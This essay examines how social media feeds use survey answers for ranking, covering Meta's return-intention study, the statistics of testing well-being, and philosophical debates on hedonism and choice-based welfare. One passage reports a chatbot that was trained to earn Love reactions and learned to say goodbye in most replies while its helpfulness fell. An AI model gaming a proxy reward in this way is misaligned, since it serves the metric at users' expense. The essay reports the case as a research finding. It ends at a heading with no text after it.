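In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, GPT-5 rated posts according to the preferences people had described in an interview, and the ratings took several minutes. The researchers suggest using the large model only for the interview and training a smaller one on each user's preferences to do the ranking.

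## Testing whether users are better off

A platform that ranks by predicted survey answers can judge the result by surveying users again, counting how many come back, or measuring their well-being. A change can improve one of these measures and worsen another. In 2020 Facebook lowered the rank of posts that it predicted users would call "bad for the world". Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). The company then adopted a weaker version, which left more of those posts in the feed but did not reduce visits.

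The word "satisfaction" doesn't always make clear which test a company used. At Kuaishou, Shao and colleagues count seven-day retention, time in the app, watch time and the number of videos viewed among their "user satisfaction metrics", along with likes, follows and comments. A platform can measure all of these without surveying users. Li and colleagues also list retention as a satisfaction metric, but they report new survey answers as well.

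### Which answers predict a return

In a Meta study, Bakhshi and colleagues used retention as the standard for choosing a survey question. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries: 76,263 on whether a video was worth the viewer's time, 58,872 on whether it matched their interests, and 63,708 on how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each survey ran separately and appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped.

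The researchers then tested whether each question helped predict who would come back the next day. A user counted as returning only if they watched more than a minimal number of videos. A baseline model predicted this from 28 days of past activity, activity on the day of the survey, what the user did with the video, the video's topic and creator, and details such as the user's age group. The researchers added one kind of survey answer at a time and tested each model on data left out of its training.

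| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning improved the predictions significantly. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

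That is a large effect for an answer about one video. The answer probably reflects the person's habits as well as the video, since someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say "very likely" after almost any tolerable video. The baseline model captures most people's habits from their past activity, but it has little data on users with a short history. A ranking system needs the part of the answer that depends on the video, and comparing one person's answers about several videos would help isolate it.

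The result for "worth your time" is also narrow. One such answer doesn't improve a forecast of whether the user will visit tomorrow when the model already has all the other information, but it may still accurately report whether the video was worth watching.

### The boost and the demotion

Meta trained a simple model to predict the return answer for any user and video, then adjusted the existing ranking score. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer:

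- if p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed amount, α;
- if p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p);
- otherwise, the score stays the same.

Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.5, which are made-up values. Videos with predictions of 0.80 and 0.95 both gain 0.10, and one at 0.50 keeps its score. A video at 0.30 loses 0.04, and one at 0.10 loses 0.14.

Bakhshi and colleagues chose the upper cut-off so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a favourable answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the demoted videos would get an unfavourable one. Excluding neutral answers, about one in five boosts and two in five demotions are therefore mistakes. Mistakes just below the lower cut-off have little effect because the penalty there starts from zero, but a video that only just passes the upper cut-off gets the whole boost.

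The A/B test lasted 14 days and produced these changes:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.004% to 0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | 0.013% to 0.091% |
| Likes, as a rate | +0.169% | 0.069% to 0.269% |
| Skips, as a rate | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
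| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

The paper describes these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Sessions per user is not a percentage, so the first figure must be a relative change, about one extra session per 3,300. It is also the least certain result in the table, with a margin of error (±0.026%) almost as large as the change.

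The table lists only statistically significant changes, and none is in survey answers, so readers can't tell whether users became more likely to say that they would return or that a video was worth their time. The test also did not measure well-being.

### Whether coming back is a benefit

Bakhshi and colleagues argue that ranking by users' intention to return creates a "natural alignment" between their experience and the platform's growth. With this ranking, people skipped fewer videos, complained less and came back slightly more often. A feed that drew people back with material they hated would probably have produced more complaints. Returning is also more deliberate than watching the next video. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the part of the user that thinks ahead decides whether to open the app.

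The return question may not have caused the fall in complaints, though. The prediction model also used signs of negative feedback as inputs, so it could have learned to demote the kinds of videos people complain about. A model trained on the "worth your time" question might have done the same. A third test group, with videos ranked using that question, would have shown how much the choice of question mattered.

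Another problem with choosing a question because it predicts return is that people may return out of habit or fear of missing out, not because they benefit. Suppose a platform tests twenty questions to find the best predictor, and one of them is "Do you often open this app without meaning to?" People who say yes may well return more than others, so the platform could choose this one, although a yes is hardly a sign that the app is good for them. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook had been regular users, yet they reported higher well-being after four weeks without it.

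Meta's researchers acknowledge part of this in their paper, where a checklist at the end includes the risk of "optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being". They also write that next-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish longer-run value to users, and that a question about one video doesn't capture the rest of the session. They suggest asking about whole sessions and following people for longer. The preprint that Bakhshi and colleagues posted in October 2025 described user feedback as a step towards AI systems that align with people's "long-term interests and values". The published version is more cautious and says "stated interests and values", though its title still refers to "Long-Term User Value".

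### What Facebook found between 2018 and 2020

Facebook's older internal tests used other standards. They are outdated because the company has changed its ranking many times since, but few platforms have let outsiders see such results.

The clearest success was in the 2020 test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, where "worth your time" predictions cut views of misinformation by 12%. The change seems to have gone beyond a test. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's guide to leaked Facebook documents, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, lists an announcement about "worth your time" and political content with the label "launch". In an April 2023 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Meta said it was still moving political ranking away from engagement and towards survey answers.

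A question that reduced misinformation in this study didn't help predict whether users would return when Meta later studied it. The two results come from different years and kinds of content, but a company that judged questions only by retention could easily discard a useful one.

The 12% figure doesn't show whether readers were better informed or happier, or what replaced the misinformation, which can itself be a problem. According to Social Media Today, when Facebook later reduced political content in general, views of what it considered high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less.

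Facebook had more trouble changing how people felt. In January 2018 it began to rank by "meaningful social interactions", a measure based on activity such as comments and shares. Zuckerberg presented the change as putting users' happiness and health first. Cunningham and colleagues cite several internal tests of it:

- In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.
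- A 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the recent ranking changes and a six-month holdout group.
- A 2019 document reported little or no significant change in satisfaction with the feed or in how relevant people found it.

A 2020 document described measures of users' feelings about Facebook as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Answers to narrower questions changed more in response to product changes. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. Participants at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues had seen the same pattern. For example, they could reduce unwanted contact from strangers to teenagers but found it hard to raise teenagers' well-being.

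A larger change may be easier to detect. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury, which studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by US school districts. The filings allege that Meta stopped the research because it disliked the results. According to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*, Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Like the experiments by Allcott and colleagues, the study is also limited because people knew they had quit and because quitting is a much bigger change than reordering the feed.

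### Why small effects need so many answers

Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To see why that is hard to detect, suppose n people in each of two groups answer a well-being survey. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between their averages has a random error of about √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect d at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 times that error, which gives:

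n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. The last column below shows how many people the platform would have to survey if 2% replied, the response rate Google reported for its item surveys.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Answers needed per group | People surveyed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 310,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 8 million |
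| 0.006 | 436,000 | 22 million |

An effect as small as the one in the last row is plausible. In the 2020 deactivation experiments, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. Detecting a tenth of that effect from a new ranking would require the 436,000 answers in each group. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, if split evenly, could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.018 standard deviations. Its null result is good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but the survey could have missed a small one.

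A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a few people. A gain of 0.006 for everyone has the same average as a gain of 0.06 for one user in ten and none for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A platform would have to identify such groups before the test and survey enough people in each.

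Behaviour is easier to measure because the platform records it for everyone. Even so, the ±0.026% margin on sessions in Meta's 14-day test implies a very large experiment. If the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the average, that margin would require about 114 million users in each group, though adjusting for each person's past activity could reduce the number considerably. Because behaviour is easier to measure, decisions are biased towards it: in the same experiment, a platform can detect a tiny loss of visits but miss a much larger loss of well-being.

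### What a test on individual users misses

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups of users see posts from the same creators and live among the same people. If a ranking system led every publisher to write angrier headlines, and this lowered everyone's well-being by the same amount, the difference between the groups would be zero.

Publishers respond to ranking. The Wall Street Journal (2021), citing internal documents, reported that some European political parties told Facebook its algorithm had led them to shift their policy positions. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Changing one user's feed for a few weeks doesn't undo these shifts.

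The same caution applies to the academic experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Removing them also reduced participants' knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect their political polarization. This is evidence about the effect of removing reshares from one person's feed. If every feed lost them, publishers would have less reason to write posts for resharing, and participants' friends would see different news too.

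A platform could measure these wider effects by changing the ranking for whole countries or regions, so that creators and audiences experience the change together. But there are few countries to compare, and events such as elections could obscure the effect. Researchers outside the company can look for sudden shifts around the dates of known changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 paper, did this with users' reactions to posts by news organizations. Such a study covers the whole system, but without a control group it is hard to separate the algorithm's effects from those of other events at the time.

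### When the ranking exploits prediction errors

Survey predictions can also become less reliable once a platform ranks by them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a model that is accurate on average can still fail. Optimization selects the highest predictions, which include the model's largest overestimates. The example below applies numbers from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) to three kinds of video. In it, a misleading feature, such as an excited voice, raises the prediction without making anyone more satisfied.

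| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past viewings | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True satisfaction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Misleading feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Prediction (0.6 × satisfaction + 0.4 × feature) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Across past viewings, the prediction correlates at 0.88 with true satisfaction, far above the 0.2 that one platform reported for its survey models. But a feed that always picked the highest prediction would show only C, and average satisfaction would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

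Meta saw something similar in its AI chatbot, which learned from users' feedback much as a feed does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when a user would give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the model's average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

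The researchers then trained two versions to seek hearts, giving the prediction more weight in the second:

| | Ordinary version | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, sometimes in every reply.

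The predictions were right in that people did give more hearts. If the researchers had checked only new hearts, the aggressive version would have looked like a success. They noticed the problem only because they also scored helpfulness and read the replies. A platform that ranks by "worth your time" similarly needs to ask at least one question that it doesn't optimize for.

A recommender can only choose among existing videos, while a chatbot can write whatever earns a high score, but choosing by predicted score can still make results worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes research by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which true quality eventually fell even when a system only generated several answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that strong optimization moves towards cases that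 were rare in the training data, where predictions are least reliable.

To detect these errors, a platform can survey people about the videos the new ranking puts at the top and compare their answers with the predictions. Checking old viewings would reveal little, because only 2% of them in the example were of kind C. The platform also has to keep some of the new answers out of training, so that it doesn't test the model on the same answers it used to train it.

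### When creators adapt

A recommender can find existing videos that get misleadingly high survey ratings, and creators can make more of them. For instance, if viewers answer a survey right after a video and remember its ending best, creators who learn this might put all their effort into the last few seconds.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated the process with written documents. One language model ranked documents for a query, and a simple statistical model identified features that the higher-ranked documents shared. A second language model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to add more of those features. A third language model assessed each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The cycle ran for 20 rounds on six kinds of content, including news and product descriptions.

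The researchers measured the rank correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its judged quality. It fell for all six kinds of content, by 0.068 on average. When the second model rewrote documents towards random features instead, the correlation fell much less for news and not at all for shopping or debate. The winning features became a weaker sign of quality, even though the documents mostly did not get worse and those about shopping improved.

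Real creators may copy each other more slowly than the simulated ones did, and a real platform would retrain its ranking model, which the simulation kept fixed. The simulation also covered AI search rather than a social feed, but a social platform could apply its central measurement by checking every few months whether survey predictions still match users' answers about newly made videos. An A/B test of the ranking would miss the decline because the same creators supply both groups.

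### When another model scores the result

Google's month-long test used one model of satisfaction to recommend items and another to judge the result. A mistake that two such models share can look like an improvement.

Suppose that 50% of viewers are satisfied with quiz clips and 60% with everything else, but both models predict 70% for quiz clips. The new ranking raises the share of quiz clips in the feed from 10% to 30%. True satisfaction falls from 59% to 57%, while the scoring model's estimate rises from 61% to 63%.

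In *RecoMind* (2025), a system for improving satisfaction within a session, the overlap is complete during training because the platform's existing prediction model both simulates the users and supplies the rewards. The researchers see this as an advantage because it discourages drastic changes that could harm real users. But training against such a simulator can't reveal errors in its predictions.

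As a precaution, a platform can check which behaviours its scoring model depends on. The method in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* removes one behaviour at a time from a user's record and estimates their satisfaction again. If the estimate changes a lot, misreading that behaviour could distort the score. The platform still has to ask real users to learn whether it has misread the behaviour.

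When few users give feedback, a platform can sometimes have the content rated instead. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) studied outdated posts, which users reported too rarely for the reports to be useful in any single A/B test. The researchers sampled items from both test groups every week for four weeks and rated them for staleness. This works because a post about last month's sale is out of date for everyone. Raters can't judge users' satisfaction this way because it depends on the viewer.

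### Keeping a holdout group for longer

Some effects take time to appear. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the score that ranks the feed, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, according to Cunningham and colleagues, they were less active than everyone else, so a test of one or two weeks would have favoured the worse feed.

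Long holdouts are useful for survey objectives too, since a benefit might fade as people get used to a better feed, or grow as they learn to trust it. In the staleness study, one group of users had the filters switched off for two months, and people with the filters dismissed fewer items and engaged more.

Both of these holdouts measured behaviour. To learn about well-being, a platform would also have to survey the two groups at the start and end, with the same questions. It would need to include people who had stopped using the app, perhaps by emailing them and offering a small payment. Otherwise, a version that drove away its unhappiest users would appear to have made users happier.

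## Whether felt experience is the right standard

A platform could survey two groups of users for years and find that one feed leaves people feeling better than the other. Whether that feed is also better for them depends on what is good for a person. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well someone's life goes. Kahneman and colleagues did not make so strong a claim in 1997.

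### The case for felt experience

The main alternative is to trust people's choices, which depend on their forecasts of how each outcome will feel. These forecasts go wrong in predictable ways. People underestimate adaptation, the tendency of feelings to fade as they get used to a change. Someone who rents a flat for its sea view may stop noticing the view within months. People also exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, an error called the focusing illusion. For example, a person who wonders whether life is happier in California thinks of the weather, which Californians don't think about for most of the day.

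Both errors can affect what users ask a feed to show them. The question "Would you like more cooking videos?" makes a user think about cooking, and they may not foresee how quickly the videos will become dull. Measuring how people felt while they watched doesn't require them to make a forecast. For similar reasons, economists have considered valuing public projects with day reconstruction instead of asking people what they would pay. Dolan and Kahneman, in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that decision utility is unlikely to yield meaningful data on how different experiences feel.

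Kahneman and colleagues add a biological reason for doubt. Memories of pleasure and pain guide later choices, but natural selection favours fitness, and an animal can be fit without being happy. In a 1954 experiment, rats that had received electric shocks later showed fear that depended on the strength of the shocks but not their duration. Such a memory keeps an animal away from danger without recording how much it suffered.

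These arguments give good reasons to doubt that choices reveal feelings, but they don't show that feelings are all that is good for a person. The main objections are to this second claim.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to do certain things and to be in contact with reality.

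Suppose a feed shows someone a video of a man rescuing a dog from a river. The viewer is moved and never learns that the man threw the dog in. The video felt as good as one of a real rescue would have, so its experienced utility is the same. Many people would still say that the viewer had lost something by being fooled.

Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine for other reasons, such as fear that it will break down or attachment to the life they already have. One way to check is to ask people whether they would leave for a real life they knew nothing about if they learned that they had been in the machine all along. Anyone who would stay, but would refuse to plug in now, is probably responding to what is familiar and not only to what is real.

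A hedonist can also say that people who refuse the machine are mistaken about their own good, just as they are when they mispredict their feelings. But mispredicting a feeling is a factual error, and measuring people's moods can show that the sea view did not delight them for years as they expected. Someone who knows exactly how the machine would feel and still refuses has made no such error, so to call them mistaken, the hedonist has to assume that only feelings matter, which is the point in dispute.

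### Higher and lower pleasures

John Stuart Mill accepted that happiness consists of pleasure but thought some pleasures were better in kind than others. To compare two pleasures, he relied on the opinion of people who had experienced both. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, it was the higher pleasure. Mill expected the pleasures of the intellect and imagination to rank above those of the body by this test.

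Adding up instant utility rules out a ranking like that. Suppose an hour of a great film feels like +8 a minute, for a total of 480. Prank clips at +2 a minute reach the same total after four hours, and a fifth hour puts them ahead. Changing the scale can raise the number of hours needed, but as long as each minute of pranks has a fixed positive value, enough minutes will outweigh the film.

Bentham knew that pleasures vary. Read notes that he listed 14 simple sources of pleasure, including wealth, piety and malevolence, and 13 of pain. He thought people could still weigh them all against each other. A follower of Bentham can reply to Mill that if the film feels better than the pranks, its instant utility should already be higher, and no separate ranking is needed. If it doesn't feel better and experienced judges still prefer it, they must value something besides how it feels.

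I find this reply persuasive as a criticism of Mill's theory, but it doesn't help hedonism much.

 

The judges still prefer the film, and a feed that maximized total pleasure would still fill their evenings with prank videos. But people who know both pleasures may say they prefer the film in order to seem cultivated, which weakens Mill's test.

### Unpleasant things worth doing

Read's example is the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master painting and got no reward for it. His feelings might add up to less than those of an ordinary contented life, yet he might have preferred the life he had. A hedonist can answer that a scale from pain to pleasure would miss the absorption he felt while painting, and that a fuller measure might rank his life higher. That could be true, but the objection still applies if he would have kept his life even after a complete measure ranked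 it lower.

Grim news is a more everyday case. Someone who watches a report on a war may feel worse for the rest of the evening and still be glad to have seen it. Part of the benefit may come later, if the report helps the viewer to vote or to talk with a refugee neighbour, and measuring feelings over a long enough period would include any pleasure that brought. But some knowledge never brings enough pleasure to make up for the distress it causes. In the experiments by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook felt somewhat better and knew less about the news. By a purely hedonic standard, the lost knowledge matters only if it later affects how someone feels. A person who wants to understand the world would count it as a loss in itself.

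Duty is different, because people often do unpleasant things for someone else's sake. A man who watches a distressing video on caring for a parent with dementia may be acting well even if it leaves him somewhat worse off. This is consistent with hedonism about a person's own good, but it means his choice to watch is poor evidence that the video was good for him.

### When people adapt to a loss

People who forget that they adapt to changes make bad forecasts of how they will feel, which is a reason to measure feelings directly. But adaptation also means that feelings can recover while a loss remains, so measuring feelings can miss the loss. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) examines what adaptation means for the choice between these two kinds of utility in public policy.

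A user might spend more and more evenings on an app and gradually lose touch with friends. After a year, the user could be used to being alone and report the same mood as before. A survey of feelings would then show no harm, even though the user has fewer people to call in a crisis and might very much want the friendships back.

A hedonist can reply that the measurement may be wrong. People who adapt can also change what they mean by a number, so a steady seven out of ten may hide a real decline. A hedonist can also reply that if the user's feelings truly have recovered, and nothing worse follows, then the harm is over, and outsiders who still see harm are making the focusing error. The second reply is more convincing about people who have never lived with the loss than about those who have. The user has lived both with and without the friends, so if the user still wants them back after thinking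 it over, ignorance probably isn't the reason, although thinking about friendship may make it seem more important than it would in daily life.

Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, concludes that such objections are serious enough for economists to keep measuring welfare by how far people get what they prefer. He also considers happiness too ambiguous as a measure of welfare, though he allows that information about it is sometimes useful. His conclusion requires that people's preferences differ from their forecasts of happiness, which researchers can test.

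### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

People might choose something that makes them unhappy because they forecast badly or because they care about something other than happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) separated these explanations by asking people both which option they would choose and which they expected to make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University.

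The surveys presented 13 hypothetical decisions. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night. Another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that allow only six. Respondents said which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose. In some versions, the question was about life satisfaction or about feeling happier during a typical week.

On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier or more satisfied 83% of the time, and the exceptions followed a pattern. The table shows some of the results for Cornell students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

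| First option or second option | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| A highly selective college or a more social one | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |

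Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit choice as a check, since it was hard to see what besides enjoyment could decide it. If carelessness explained the other reversals, they should have gone in both directions about equally, as they did for the fruit. Instead, many students picked the career or college they expected to make them less happy. In all seven decisions that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when forecasting their happiness.

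The students also rated each option on 11 other aspects of life. Forecasts of their own happiness explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. The most important of these were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered more in big decisions, such as the choice between a passion and a career, where adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

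These reversals can't come from bad forecasts, because each choice conflicts with the person's own forecast. Benjamin and colleagues note that some earlier researchers blamed a different error, in which people give too little weight to their feelings and too much to things they can count, such as salary. But only 7% of the students said that any such reversals were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

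The choices were imaginary, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. The average gap between choice and forecast was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when separate groups answered them. A forecast also doesn't show how the chosen life would feel. Even so, the surveys are good evidence that many people would knowingly trade some happiness for something else.

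These results are weaker evidence about feeds. Choosing a video is more like choosing a piece of fruit than choosing a career, and people choosing fruit nearly always picked what they expected to enjoy. The gap between what people choose and what they expect to enjoy may matter more for the choice to spend every evening on an app.

### A standard based on choice

If people care about more than happiness, an economist might go back to their choices as the standard, but choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes respecting choices where they agree and admitting uncertainty where they don't.

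They describe each decision by two things. One is the set of available options, X. The other is an ancillary condition, *d*, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect which option is better for the person. The time of the decision is an example, and so is the option that happens to be the default. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, under this condition:

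x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y in any relevant decision (X, *d*) where both x and y are available.

By this standard, tea is better than coffee for someone who picks it whatever the menu looks like, but neither is better for someone who picks whichever drink is at the top of the menu.

The relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, and the person must choose one of the three. They can't choose b, because a is available. They can't choose c, because b is available, or a, because c is. That leaves nothing to choose, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any relation that ranks more options sometimes overrules a choice that counts as relevant.

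#### Leaving out suspect choices

When too many choices conflict, P* ranks very little. Bernheim and Rangel would then drop decisions in which the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because they overlooked something, forgot it, or wrongly forecast what would follow. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right. Their choice to step out isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and their other, sound choices contradict it.

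Evidence other than the choice itself can show that a person misunderstood what they were choosing. A simple test of what the person knew may be enough, and Bernheim and Rangel also allow evidence from brain research. But economists can use this evidence only to exclude choices. They must still rely on the choices that remain and can't replace them with a measure of happiness. In a later paper, Bernheim writes that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties.

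The two approaches may be closer in practice than this suggests. One reason for economists to drop a choice is that it rested on a wrong forecast of feelings, and research on experienced utility has found many such forecasts. If economists dropped every such choice, they might have few left.

### The midnight clip

Suppose Lena opens a video app at midnight. It offers a 25-minute compilation of pranks and a five-minute song, after which she would go to sleep. She watches the pranks. At noon, the app lets her decide what it will offer that night, and she chooses the song over the pranks.

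Lena's decision at noon conflicts with her enjoyment at midnight only if she was deciding what to watch at midnight. If she only declined to watch prank videos during her lunch break, she might enjoy them more at night.

To apply a hedonic standard, suppose the pranks feel like +3 a minute, the song feels like +2, and sleep is neutral. Staying up also makes Lena feel worse by half a point a minute for three hours the next morning. When the pranks end, they have given her 75 points, compared with 10 for the song. The next morning subtracts 90, which brings the total for the pranks to −15.

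| Standard | What the feed should show Lena at midnight |
|---|---|
| Decision utility, inferred from her midnight clicks | The pranks |
| Total utility until the pranks end | The pranks |
| Total utility including the next morning | The song |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting both choices | Either |
| Bernheim and Rangel, dropping the midnight choice | The song |
| Bernheim and Rangel, dropping the noon choice | The pranks |

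The hedonic answer depends on how long the platform measures. Here the longer period is clearly better, because the tired morning is part of Lena's life too.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same kind of conflict. Some people would trust the noon choice because Lena makes it at a distance from temptation. Others would trust the midnight choice because the reward is then in front of her, whereas at noon she thinks about it too abstractly to appreciate it. Her choices alone can't settle which view is right. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she has to answer at some particular time, and if she answers at noon, she is again judging from a distance.

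Counting also doesn't settle whether Lena's choices favour the pranks or the song, because the answer depends on whether we count nights or hours of the day. She may have picked the pranks on 29 nights and used the noon setting once, but she might have picked the song at any hour before midnight.

Evidence that Lena misunderstood one of her options could settle which choice the platform should follow. If the app wrongly said the compilation lasted five minutes, she made her midnight choice on false information, and the platform should follow her noon choice. If she rejected the pranks at noon because she confused them with a crueller series, the midnight choice should count. Being tired is not enough by itself to discount a choice, since she may still have known exactly what she was choosing.

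#### Choosing has feelings of its own

Lena might also reject the pranks at noon because asking for them makes her feel childish. She wouldn't feel that way if the feed played them without her asking. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* illustrates this problem with Norma, who would like a third party to give her all of a sum of money. When she divides the money herself, she splits it equally because she would feel responsible for taking everything. She would still feel responsible if she handed the decision to someone certain to give her everything, so she would make the decision herself and split the money. Her choices therefore wrongly suggest that she would most like to receive an equal split.

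The paper's solution combines the two approaches. Researchers use people's reports to estimate the mental states each option produces, then use people's choices to learn which combinations of states they prefer. For Lena, amusement, embarrassment and tiredness could all count, weighted by her own preferences. This would handle van Gogh's case if what he valued was a sense of purpose. It wouldn't distinguish the staged rescue from the real one, because a viewer who never learns the truth is in the same mental state after both.

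### Where "worth your time" fits

When Lena says whether the pranks were worth her time, she is making a considered judgment, which can differ from how much she enjoyed them. For a hedonist, her answer is indirect evidence at best, and it would be better to ask how she felt. Asking whether the pranks were worth her time is closer to the right question for someone who thinks that knowledge or purpose is good in itself.

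In the Denver surveys, answers about life satisfaction explained 65% of the variation in people's imaginary choices, compared with 55% for answers about feeling happier during a typical week. In the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, by contrast, enjoyment agreed with choice, while people thought their time better spent on articles they were less likely to pick. The results may differ because people consider an imaginary job offer with some detachment but pick an article on impulse.

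Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't use the answer directly, since Lena gives up nothing by tapping "no", but the answer could still help show that a choice was suspect. If she says no because the thumbnail promised a different video, she misunderstood what she was choosing, and the platform has grounds to set that choice aside. If she says no because she knew she would be tired and watched anyway, she understood her options, and the choice still counts. To tell these cases apart, the platform would have to ask why, as YouTube already does when viewers give a video one or two stars.

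## Whether surveys avoid paternalism or move it

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. A feed that ranks by survey answers steers people. If Lena has called prank videos a waste of time, her app may show her a song at midnight instead of the prank video she would have clicked. Defenders reply that the feed steers users by their own judgments. That defense is stronger the more those judgments come from the user rather than the platform.

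### Kinds of paternalism

Hard paternalism removes an option or penalizes people for choosing it, as a ban on a drug does. Soft paternalism leaves every option open but makes one easier to pick, such as by putting fruit at the front of a canteen. Ranking is soft, because a user can still search for a video that has dropped to 400th place. But hardly anyone scrolls that far, so a low rank can have nearly the same effect as removal.

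It also matters whether an intervention corrects a person's means or overrides her ends. A satnav that sends a driver round a traffic jam corrects her means, since it gets her home sooner, as she wants. Most drivers would welcome that, but they would resent a satnav that overrode their ends by sending them past a gym because they ought to exercise.

A feed can correct a user's means or override their ends. Ranking a video lower because its thumbnail promises something it doesn't contain corrects the means. If the platform ranks all comedy lower because it considers comedy trivial, it overrides the ends of anyone who came to laugh. A platform that changes a ranking for money, for convenience or for the sake of other people isn't acting paternalistically.

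### The case that surveys avoid it

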